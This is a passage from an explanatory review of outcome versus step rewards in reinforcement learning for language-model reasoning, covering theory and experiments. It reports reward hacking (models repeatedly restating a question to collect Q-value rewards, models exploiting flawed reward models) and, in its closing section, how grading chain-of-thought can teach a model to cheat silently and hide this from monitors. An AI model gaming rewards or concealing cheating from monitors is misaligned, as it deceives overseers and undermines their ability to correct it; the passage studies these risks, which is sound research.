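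In one of Emadi's examples, a factory has 10,000 test results and an initial signal strength of 0.2. The critical horizon is about 47 steps if η is 0.85 and 72 if η is 0.90. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so at η = 0.85, ten times as many results would add about 14 steps.

The analysis assumes that one fixed policy produces all the attempts, that the process is Markov on merged states (such as "valid so far"), and that every step weakens the signal. It also makes the restrictive assumption that a learner can judge a step only by the final outcome. For example, a chain might have two merged states, good and bad, and stay in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. After 20 steps, starting in the good state instead of the bad one raises the chance of ending in the good state by only 1.2 percentage points. Detecting this difference from outcomes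 takes thousands of attempts. But a learner that recognizes the two states can see from about 100 attempts that the good state usually persists at every step, and infer that starting there helps.

Emadi places the model outside the conditions of Jia and colleagues because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the horizon. The coefficient does grow this way if the state is the full text, but not if texts are merged into a few states that appear often in the data, as in the two-state chain. The critical horizon is therefore most relevant when texts fall into a few equivalent groups but the learner doesn't know which texts belong together.

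### Measuring coverage

The best possible coverage for a problem is the inverse of the base model's success rate, so researchers can estimate it by sampling. To find out whether it becomes exponentially worse on longer problems, they would need the success rate at each length. Two simple models of failure lead to very different results:

| Steps in the solution | Success if 2% of steps are wrong | Success with one hard decision |
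|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 20% |
| 50 | 36% | 20% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 20% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 20% |

In the middle column, any wrong step spoils the solution, and the coverage coefficient rises from 1.2 at 10 steps to about 24,000 at 500. In the last column, the model gets the one hard decision right 20% of the time and everything else is easy, so the coefficient stays at 5. Real models could show either pattern or a mixture.

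Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu made a related measurement on Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, which has had further training for reasoning. The likelihood quantile was higher for Qwen3-8B over most of the range, but at the low end it was zero for both models. They interpret this as a sign that the further training didn't help with problems the base model had no real chance of solving.

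With 64 samples, however, a measured rate of zero doesn't mean success is practically impossible. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, and a success rate of 4.5% is still compatible with no successes at 95% confidence. Coefficients of 100 and 10<sup>12</sup> can therefore both produce a measured rate of zero, although outcome rewards could work well with the first and would be hopeless with the second. The measurement also doesn't group the problems by length.

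For long problems, researchers could supplement sampling by multiplying the token probabilities that the base model assigns to a known correct solution. The product is a lower limit on the success rate, even when that rate is too small to measure by sampling. The limit may be far too low, because it counts only one wording of the solution. Problems with easily guessed answers need separate treatment. On the 64-bit parity problem, a model that writes random sub-results gets the right answer half the time, so its success rate is almost no evidence of whether it can write the correct steps.

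## Whether step rewards can be made from final outcomes

Accurate step rewards can replace an exponential search for a whole solution with a short search at each step. If a program could compute these rewards from final answers, nobody would need to mark the steps. One way is to fit step rewards to recorded totals by least squares, but this can give misleading scores for individual steps. Researchers working with language models usually take the more direct approach of having a model finish a partial solution many times.

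### Scoring a step by finishing the solution

Each such continuation is called a rollout. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used rollouts to label solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Their method has four stages:

1. A model writes a solution in steps.
2. After each step, a second model, the completer, receives the problem and the steps so far and finishes the solution N times.
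3. A program compares the N final answers with the known answer.
4. The step gets either a soft label, which is the share of right answers, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise.

If three of eight completions are right, for example, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight completions per step. They then trained a reward model on the hard labels so that it could score new steps without generating completions.

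The labelling takes a lot of computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *SCAN* that a single ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts, eight for each step. Finding only the first wrong step takes fewer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, does this by binary search. If the completer can still succeed from the middle of the solution, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Ten steps then require at most four checks, or 32 rollouts.

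### Why the score should measure progress

A soft label estimates a quantity that reinforcement learning calls a Q-value. For a policy μ, Q<sup>μ</sup>(s, a) is the average reward from taking action a in state s and following μ from then on. The value V<sup>μ</sup>(s) is the average reward from following μ right away. The difference between them is the advantage function,

A<sup>μ</sup>(s, a) = Q<sup>μ</sup>(s, a) − V<sup>μ</sup>(s).

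If only the final answer is rewarded, a step's advantage is the change it makes in the success rate. A step that raises the rate from 40% to 55% has an advantage of 0.15.

Using Q-values as step rewards counts delayed rewards more than once. Suppose that action b gives a reward of 0.7 immediately, action a gives 0.6 one step later, and there are no other choices. The Q-values for b are 0.7 at the first step and 0 at the second, which add up to 0.7. For a they are 0.6 at both steps, because the first Q-value already includes the reward that arrives at the second step. They add up to 1.2, so a learner that maximizes the sum of Q-values chooses a, the worse action.

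Advantages don't have this problem. If μ picks a and b equally often, the value at the start is 0.65. The advantage is +0.05 for b and −0.05 for a at the first step, and 0 at the second step, where there is only one option, so the learner picks b.

This works in general because an advantage equals the immediate reward plus the change in value from one state to the next, on average. When we add up the advantages over an attempt, the intermediate values cancel, and only the total reward minus the starting value is left. This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

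J(π) − J(μ) = E<sub>π</sub>[A<sup>μ</sup>(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) + … + A<sup>μ</sup>(s<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>H</sub>)].

J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward. Jia and colleagues conclude that the advantage function of any policy, good or bad, can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best.

They also bound the damage from inaccurate estimates. If the fitted advantages have a root-mean-square error of e, and the learner's policy is within ε of the best according to these fitted scores, its true value is within

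2H · √C · e + ε

of the best. Here C is a coverage coefficient for the data that the error refers to, and it compares those data with every possible policy. For 20 steps, C = 4 and e = 0.001, the first term is 0.08. If the state is the whole text, C can again be exponentially large.

Jia and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for Q-values, even exact ones. In their counterexample, the first action gives no reward and leads to either state 1 or state 2. State 1 offers a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and state 2 between 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ always goes to state 1 and would take the smaller reward in either state.

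| First choice, then the larger reward | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| State 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With Q-values as rewards, the learner goes to state 2 and loses 1/3.

Language models can exploit this flaw by restating the question. Suppose a strong completer solves a problem 90% of the time from the question alone. A restatement leaves that chance unchanged, so it has an advantage of 0 but a Q-value of 0.9, and the model can collect this Q-value as a reward again and again. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observed this behaviour in *Rewarding Progress* when they used Q-values from strong completers in reinforcement learning. The trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it.

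### Which model should finish the solutions

Exact advantages preserve the best policy whichever model they come from, but learners have to estimate them. Suppose a task requires 20 correct binary steps and the completer chooses at random. After a correct first step, it succeeds on average once in 524,288 tries. The chance that any of eight rollouts succeeds is about 1 in 65,000, so correct and incorrect first steps almost always both score zero. The true advantage of the correct step is positive but only about one in a million. Rollouts can distinguish correct from incorrect steps only after a prefix that is correct and nearly complete, which the random policy hardly ever produces.

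A model's own rollouts add no new information, even when they often succeed. According to Setlur and colleagues, using a policy's own advantages as step rewards gives exactly the same policy-gradient update as outcome rewards alone, because a standard policy-gradient algorithm already computes these advantages.

For example, suppose that a model solving the 64-bit parity problem gets each of the 31 steps right with probability 0.9. In any one attempt, rollouts give right and wrong last steps clearly different scores, but the wrong one scores higher whenever the number of earlier mistakes is odd. That happens in 49.94% of attempts, so the differences almost cancel out, leaving the same average of 0.001 as with plain outcome rewards. Extra rollouts can reduce the noise in this average but can't make it larger.

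Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different policy, which they call the prover, to finish the solutions. They train the base policy π with the step score

Q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) + α · A<sup>μ</sup>(s, a),

where μ is the prover and α sets the weight of its advantages. A very weak prover fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so neither can tell good steps from bad ones. They prove that a useful prover must distinguish the base policy's steps well without disagreeing too strongly with the base policy about which ones are good.

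One way to make a prover is to sample K completions from the base policy and keep a correct one if there is one. If the base policy succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)<sup>K</sup>. The table shows how much a good step raises the prover's success rate, in percentage points.

| Effect of the step on the base policy | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
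| From 2% to 6% | 4 | 14 | 39 |
| From 30% to 50% | 20 | 18 | 0.001 |

A large K makes the signal much stronger where the base policy rarely succeeds but eliminates it where the base policy already succeeds fairly often. In experiments with the smallest of three Gemma models, K = 4 worked better for search than 2 or 32.

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, then trained separate models to predict the prover's advantages. They used these predictions to guide a beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising after each step. The search was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome reward model, and it used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

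In reinforcement learning, the step scores improved test accuracy by about 7% over outcome rewards and needed about a sixth as many samples. Earlier automated step rewards had gained only 1 to 2%. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for the 9-billion-parameter model, so the benefit doesn't depend on a stronger teacher. With beam search, the trained models also solved many problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

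The performance difference lemma's guarantee doesn't fully cover this method. The lemma concerns the sum of advantages over a whole attempt, while Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own advantage. If a step were also credited with the prover's later advantages, the sum would be the final outcome minus a number that doesn't depend on the step, so the extra term would have no more effect than an outcome reward. Crediting each step separately avoids this problem but can favour a bad step.

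In the counterexample from Jia and colleagues, once the learner has mastered the second step, going to state 1 scores 1 + 0 and going to state 2 scores 2/3 + α/2. If α is above 2/3, the learner chooses state 2, even though the advantages are exact.

### How accurate the labels are

A label can be wrong because the completer fails after a correct step or succeeds after a wrong one. With hard labels, more rollouts make the first error less common but the second more common. For example, the completer might succeed 5% of the time after a correct step on a hard problem, but 20% of the time after a wrong step on an easier problem, where it often corrects the mistake.

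| Rollouts per step | Correct step labelled wrong | Wrong step labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 59% |
| 8 | 66% | 83% |
| 32 | 19% | 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the hard labels were correct. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, which they attribute to wrong steps receiving positive labels. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels, but reward models trained on them performed about as well as those trained on hard labels.

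Step labels are even less reliable when the final answer is easy to guess. In the 64-bit problem, eight rollouts by a model that writes random sub-results give almost every step before the last a hard label of 1, whether the step is right or wrong.

On harder mathematics, rollout labels do worse than labels from other sources. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a language model that judged each step directly. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, and a third on 264,000 human-labelled examples. In one test, the reward models had to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none. The F1 score for this test, out of 100, combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. In the other test, the reward models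 picked one of eight solutions to each problem.

| Source of labels | Finding errors, average F1 | Finding errors, Omni-MATH (harder problems) | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite order. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain that rollouts measure the chance of future success, not whether the current step is correct. Some solutions also reach the right answer through flawed steps, so a reward model that gives such steps high scores is not penalized when only the final answer is checked.

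Setlur and colleagues disagree that a step reward should measure correctness, because a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. A score for future success is appropriate for training a model to get more answers right, but checking whether the reasoning is sound requires a score for correctness.

Discarding doubtful cases makes the labels more accurate. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge model agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on that subset found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. *StepWiser* (2025) combines the two sources differently by training a judge model on step labels derived from verified final answers.

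Ding and colleagues improved the labels without a judge. They measured how often each of four completers solved each problem from the start, and compared the completers' labels with human labels. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated in problems the completer rarely solved. Stronger completers often placed the first error too late on problems they usually solved, because they could recover from the first mistake.

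Their method therefore uses only problems that the model usually solves, and runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. For each step near the estimated error, it also divides the completer's success rate after that step by its success rate from the start of the problem, and caps the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem 50% of the time from the start and 45% of the time after a given step, the step scores 0.9.

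With a completer of 1.5 billion parameters, this method took 6% of the computation of ordinary rollout labelling. The F1 score for finding errors rose from 19.9 to 59.1. The method uses less computation partly because it leaves out the problems that the completer mostly fails to solve, where outcome rewards also provide the least guidance.

### Training against imperfect scores

Even imperfect labels can improve training. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with each of two kinds of reward:

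| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Step rewards from rollout labels | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The outcome rewards in this comparison came from a trained model rather than an exact check of the answer, so the table doesn't show that step rewards would beat an exact check.

The reward model became less useful as the policy changed. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among 256 solutions with the reward model gave 37.3% accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. Afterwards, the reward model gave 41.1% and voting 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. The policy may also have learned to write solutions that the reward model overrates. In a related experiment, accuracy with 7-billion-parameter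 reward models fell as the number of candidate solutions rose, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score highly.

How much harm an error does depends on which outputs it affects. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for scores of whole outputs, using a simple policy that follows exact gradients on a single prompt. Each output has its own adjustable score, which determines its probability. In the simplest case, this score changes at the rate

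π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of output y, r(y) its reward and V the average reward. An output therefore gains ground if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8, so the best output's score grows at a rate of 0.018 and the mediocre output's score at 0.16. The mediocre output soon has most of the probability, and progress toward the best one nearly stops. If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, its score falls and the best output's score keeps growing. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount if the best output is rare enough at the start.

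Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong reward for an output that the model rarely writes, or a wrong reward that is still below average (unless it is for the best output). The harmful errors give a bad output a high reward, or a middling reward if the model is more likely to write it than the best output. By analogy, rollout labels probably do the most harm when they mark a flawed step as correct and the model often takes that step.

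If every correct step earns a point, an attempt that goes wrong at the end still gets most of the reward, and a model may keep producing such attempts. Exact advantages don't give this partial credit, because they add up to the same total for every failed attempt at a problem. Suppose the success rate starts at 20%, rises to 50% and then 90%, and falls to zero after a mistake. The advantages are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9, which sum to −0.2.

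Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both kinds of reward usually worked. In some cases, though, partial credit quickly taught both constraints even though one was much easier at the start, and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

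A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works in training. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 different reward models and compared the improvement with how accurately each reward model ranked responses. An accuracy measure that ignores errors unlikely to do harm usually predicted the improvement better than the standard measure, but its correlation with the improvement was still below 0.4.

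## What experiments with language models show

Researchers have compared the two kinds of supervision on language models since 2022. The results seem to conflict, partly because some studies train the solver while others train only a reward model, and partly because the studies define a good step differently.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They trained one version of the model to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. The other version learned from final answers, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. In each of five rounds, it generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the right answer.

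With majority voting at test time, the imitating model got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the outcome-trained model 23.5%. The models differed more in their reasoning. Annotators checked 200 correctly answered problems for each model and found a wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. These figures imply that the imitating model gave a right answer with sound reasoning on about 69% of problems, and the outcome-trained model on about 61%. The annotators often disagreed. The outcome-trained model's 19.8% would be 7.9% if a wrong step counted only when both annotators found it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

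Outcome training needed only one to four tokens of human labels per problem, compared with hundreds for imitation. But it needed much more computation, because each round generated 96 solutions for each of 7,118 training problems, or about 680,000 attempts.

This comparison changes the learning method as well as the labels, so it isn't a clean test of outcome rewards against step rewards. In a second experiment, which comes closer, Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on final-answer correctness and another on human marks for each step, then used each to train the imitating model further. Training with the outcome-based reward model gave a final-answer error of 12.7% and a reasoning error of 3.4%, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for the step-based one.

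The outcome-trained reward model had apparently learned to judge whether steps were correct. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. This fits Jia and colleagues' argument that outcome data contain information about the steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn that the effect may not carry over to tasks where faulty reasoning often leads to a right answer.

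### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues found that step labels had a clear advantage on the harder MATH problems. In their controlled experiment, they sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained three series of reward models on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model trained on step labels to provide labels instead. One series learned from the large model's labels for each step up to the first mistake, one from its label for the whole solution, and one from a check of the final answer.

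Each reward model then selected the solution it scored highest out of 500 for each test problem. The models trained on steps selected correct answers more often than the others at every dataset size. Among the others, models trained on the large model's labels did better than those trained on the answer check, which marks a solution as correct even when wrong reasoning led to the right answer.

The solver never changed, so the experiment measured how well a reward model ranks solutions rather than how good a policy can become, which is the subject of the theorems. The experiment also didn't vary the number of steps in the problems, so it can't show whether the advantage of step labels grows polynomially or exponentially with that number.

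### Outcome rewards at large scale

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the response had the required format (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). During 10,400 training updates, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

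The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at each problem and computes the advantage of attempt i as

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

If all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 16 only 7% of the time, but a model with a 0.1% chance fails all 16 98% of the time. The base model's initial accuracy suggests that it often had successes to learn from, as the theories of outcome-based learning require. There was no parallel run with step rewards, so the result shows that outcome rewards can be enough for a strong base model, but not that they work better than step rewards.

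DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes. Its developers had observed that during long training runs a model finds and exploits errors in such scores, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model would have taken more computation and complicated the process. They also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label steps reliably at scale. These objections to imperfect, learned scores don't count against exact step rewards like those in the theorems.

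Worked solutions still helped a smaller model more than outcome-based reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47.0% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning brought a Qwen model of the same size to 72.6%, using about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions from the DeepSeek-R1 project. But those solutions came from a larger model that had gained much of its skill from outcome rewards, and the developers had kept only the solutions with correct answers.

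### Longer chains

The theories differ most on long chains, so the most informative experiments vary the length. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) vary it using a step reward that measures progress toward the answer. They extract the intermediate results from one reference solution per problem, and each stretch of the model's text gets a reward for the new results it reaches. Reaching a later result also counts as reaching every result it depends on, so a correct final answer always gets the full reward, even if the model found it by another route. Therefore, if some policy can always reach the answer, the best policies are the same as with outcome rewards.

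The simplest task consists of n independent number puzzles, and the model receives an outcome reward of 1 only if it solves all of them. If it solves each with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient is proportional to p<sup>n/2</sup>, so the number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows as 1/p<sup>n</sup>. For p = 0.7, this factor is 17 for 8 puzzles, about 300 for 16 and about 5,200 for 24. With a separate reward for each puzzle, the ratio improves as n grows. In the experiments, the advantage of separate rewards did grow rapidly with the number of puzzles.

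Fu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on word problems from GSM-Infinite, a generator that controls how many steps a problem needs. Gemini, another language model, compared Qwen's attempts with the reference results. The table shows success rates after the same number of training tokens.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
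| Correctness of each segment, as judged by Gemini | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Progress, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, one score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Outcome rewards worked well on the short problems but hardly at all on the longer ones. At 16 steps, partial credit produced most of the gain, even when it was given as a single score for the whole attempt. At 24 steps, partial credit helped only when it was assigned to the segment responsible for it. Rewarding logical correctness worked worse than rewarding the final answer at every length, so denser rewards are not always better.

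The progress rewards use a reference solution that the outcome-trained model never receives, so the comparison controls for the number of training tokens but not for the information each model gets. It also doesn't test outcome rewards with a deliberate mixture of short and long problems, which greatly improved Qwen's accuracy in experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues.

Fu and colleagues trained a model on problems it almost never solves, selecting those on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 16 attempts of up to 8,000 tokens each. Outcome rewards did not improve the model, as the coverage results predict. Progress rewards did, especially when the model could later write up to 16,000 tokens. Training with a limit of 4,000 tokens worked at least as well as training with 8,000. With the 8,000-token limit, the model learned to guess early and stop, probably to finish within the limit. With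 the 4,000-token limit, it never reached an answer, so its only rewards came from intermediate results.

On less extreme mathematics problems, the benefit of progress rewards was small and inconsistent. Progress rewards led to 53.5% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 56.0% for outcome rewards, but on another competition, HMMT, they led by 37.9% to 35.4%. Direct imitation of the reference solutions lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 51.0% to 9.8%. Correct steps are therefore not always good training material, even though imitation worked very well with DeepSeek's solutions.

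How far a model can go beyond its training problems also depends on the kind of reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, using a 107-million-parameter model whose pretraining data they fully controlled. The problems were based on stories about people exchanging objects. Pretraining used chains of up to four events with few distractions, and reinforcement learning then used various combinations of longer chains and more distractions.

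When models tracked events forward, they improved on combinations outside the reinforcement learning data roughly 50 to 70% as much as on those inside it. When they worked backward to a missing event, their performance outside the data fell below the pretrained model's on average. Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem that practice on easy problems extends to all harder ones may therefore not apply to every kind of reasoning. With the same budget, a uniform mixture of difficulties also worked better than a sequence from easy to hard. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that a mixture can create its own curriculum, although the reward in this study depended on the written steps as well as the answer.

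### Long documents and agents

Some tasks have intermediate steps that a program can check, such as finding the right passages in a long document. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) had models list the passages they considered relevant before answering, and rewarded them for correct selections as well as correct answers. They also prove that rewarding only the answer can give a weak signal. If a passage is useful only together with others, the gradient for selecting it is at most proportional to the probability that the model has already selected those others.

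Suppose an answer requires five passages and the model selects each independently with probability 0.3. When it selects one of them, it also selects the other four only 0.8% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, this rises to 66%. A direct reward for each correct passage doesn't depend on whether the model also selects the others.

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 46,000 questions about documents of up to 64,000 tokens. With outcome rewards alone, the models soon stopped getting better at finding the relevant passages. The additional reward removed this plateau, and all three models did better with it than with outcome rewards alone. The largest model's score on RULER-QA, a test of question answering over long texts, rose from 73.2 to 88.9. A much larger model had to write the training questions and mark the relevant passages.

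Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, tested agents, which are models that act through tools such as search. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they rewarded agents for finding the evidence that the dataset's annotators had marked. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, made a similar comparison on GSM8K with a very small model. Their step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched the reference solution's, with a penalty for long chains.

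| Reward | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | HotpotQA, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| Both | 57.4% | 61.4% |

The HotpotQA agent scored 46.8% before training, so rewarding evidence alone hardly helped. The results probably differ because the step rewards cover different parts of the task. In a word problem, the last calculation usually produces the answer, so a reward for matching calculations also rewards the right answer. In HotpotQA, the model must still answer the question after finding the evidence, and a reward for evidence alone doesn't cover that step.

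Combining step and outcome rewards doesn't reliably help. On GSM8K, a mixture with 10% weight on the steps and 90% on the outcome reached 49.3%, less than either reward alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the annotators' reference evidence with automatic checks. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 60.2% with these checks and 58.3% with a language model as judge. Across five tests of question answering, programming and mathematics, the checks raised the average score over outcome-only training by 3.1 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. Some of the gains are very small. The smaller model's improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% on AIME 2025 means two more correct answers out of 30. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents worked over short horizons.

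### Predictions without a direct test

These studies don't test the lower bound for gradient training on answer-only examples, because the models they train on outcomes write out their reasoning. The relevant evidence still comes from the small-scale work on parity.

The polynomial guarantee of Jia and colleagues is also untested. A direct test would use fixed datasets whose coverage stays the same as the chains get longer, and would measure how many attempts a learner needs with each kind of reward. Fu and colleagues found an exponential gap, but in their experiments the model collects its own data, and coverage gets worse with length because the base model succeeds less often. The outcome in their number puzzles also depends on every part being right, whereas the guarantee requires the outcome to be the sum of the step rewards. Their result is therefore compatible with the guarantee.

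There is more support for the prediction that outcome rewards work only if the base model already solves some of the problems. But finding the point where step rewards become necessary would require training several base models of different strength on the same problems with each kind of reward. Xu and colleagues tested only two model sizes, which is too few to reveal a threshold, especially since they fine-tuned the two with different methods.

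### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The theorems compare two ways to reach the same goal, but in practice step rewards can change the goal. Uesato and colleagues asked one of their outcome-trained models how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. The answer, 12, is right, so only a step reward would penalize the mistake.

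A student who wants to learn the method needs correct steps. Comparing final-answer accuracy can't settle which reward is better for that purpose, because it doesn't measure whether the steps are correct, which is part of what the step reward is meant to improve.

In mathematics, wrong reasoning usually makes a right answer less likely, so the goals of reasoning correctly and answering correctly stay fairly close. Uesato and colleagues expect such goals to diverge more in other areas. For instance, an assistant could raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

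Step rewards also don't guarantee sound reasoning. On 45 GSM8K questions, Palandye and colleagues rated 22% of the step-trained model's solutions as logically valid, compared with 40% of the outcome-trained model's. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but it contradicts the claim in their abstract that step rewards produced more valid steps. The step-trained model wrote much longer solutions, with repetitions and contradictions. A smaller share of its steps matched the reference calculations, although the reward was meant to encourage such matches.

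One way to pursue both goals is to reward good steps only when the answer is right. Zhu and colleagues gave a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 0.2 for a right answer with faulty steps, and 1 for a right answer with correct steps. This discourages lucky answers, but a model that never reaches the right answer learns nothing, so the method loses the main advantage of step rewards on hard problems.

### Scoring text that people want to monitor

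Some safety researchers object to scoring the chain of thought for a different reason. People or other models can read it to find out whether a system is cheating or planning something harmful. If training penalises signs of this in the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave them out while still behaving the same way.

Suppose a model can attempt a programming task honestly, which passes the tests 60% of the time, or cheat, which always passes. At first, 70% of its attempts are honest, 29% cheat and mention it in the chain of thought, and 1% cheat without mentioning it. A grader gives zero to any attempt whose reasoning mentions cheating. Honest attempts then earn 0.6 on average, open cheating earns 0 and silent cheating earns 1, compared with an overall average of 0.43, so training reinforces silent cheating most. If the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model would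 also learn to cheat, but it would have no incentive to hide this from a monitor.

The risk of such concealment depends on what the grader can verify. A program that recalculates each line of arithmetic makes it difficult, but if a judge looks for suspicious wording, the model can satisfy the judge by rephrasing.

Outcome rewards don't ensure readable reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. They also based the safety reward on the whole response, including the reasoning, but based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary.

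Uesato and colleagues suggest that step feedback could make systems safer because it favours reasoning that people understand. If people judge each action on its own merits, a system also gains nothing from an action that manipulates later ratings. But they caution that the written steps may not represent the computation inside the network. In that case, a model can earn high step scores for an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.
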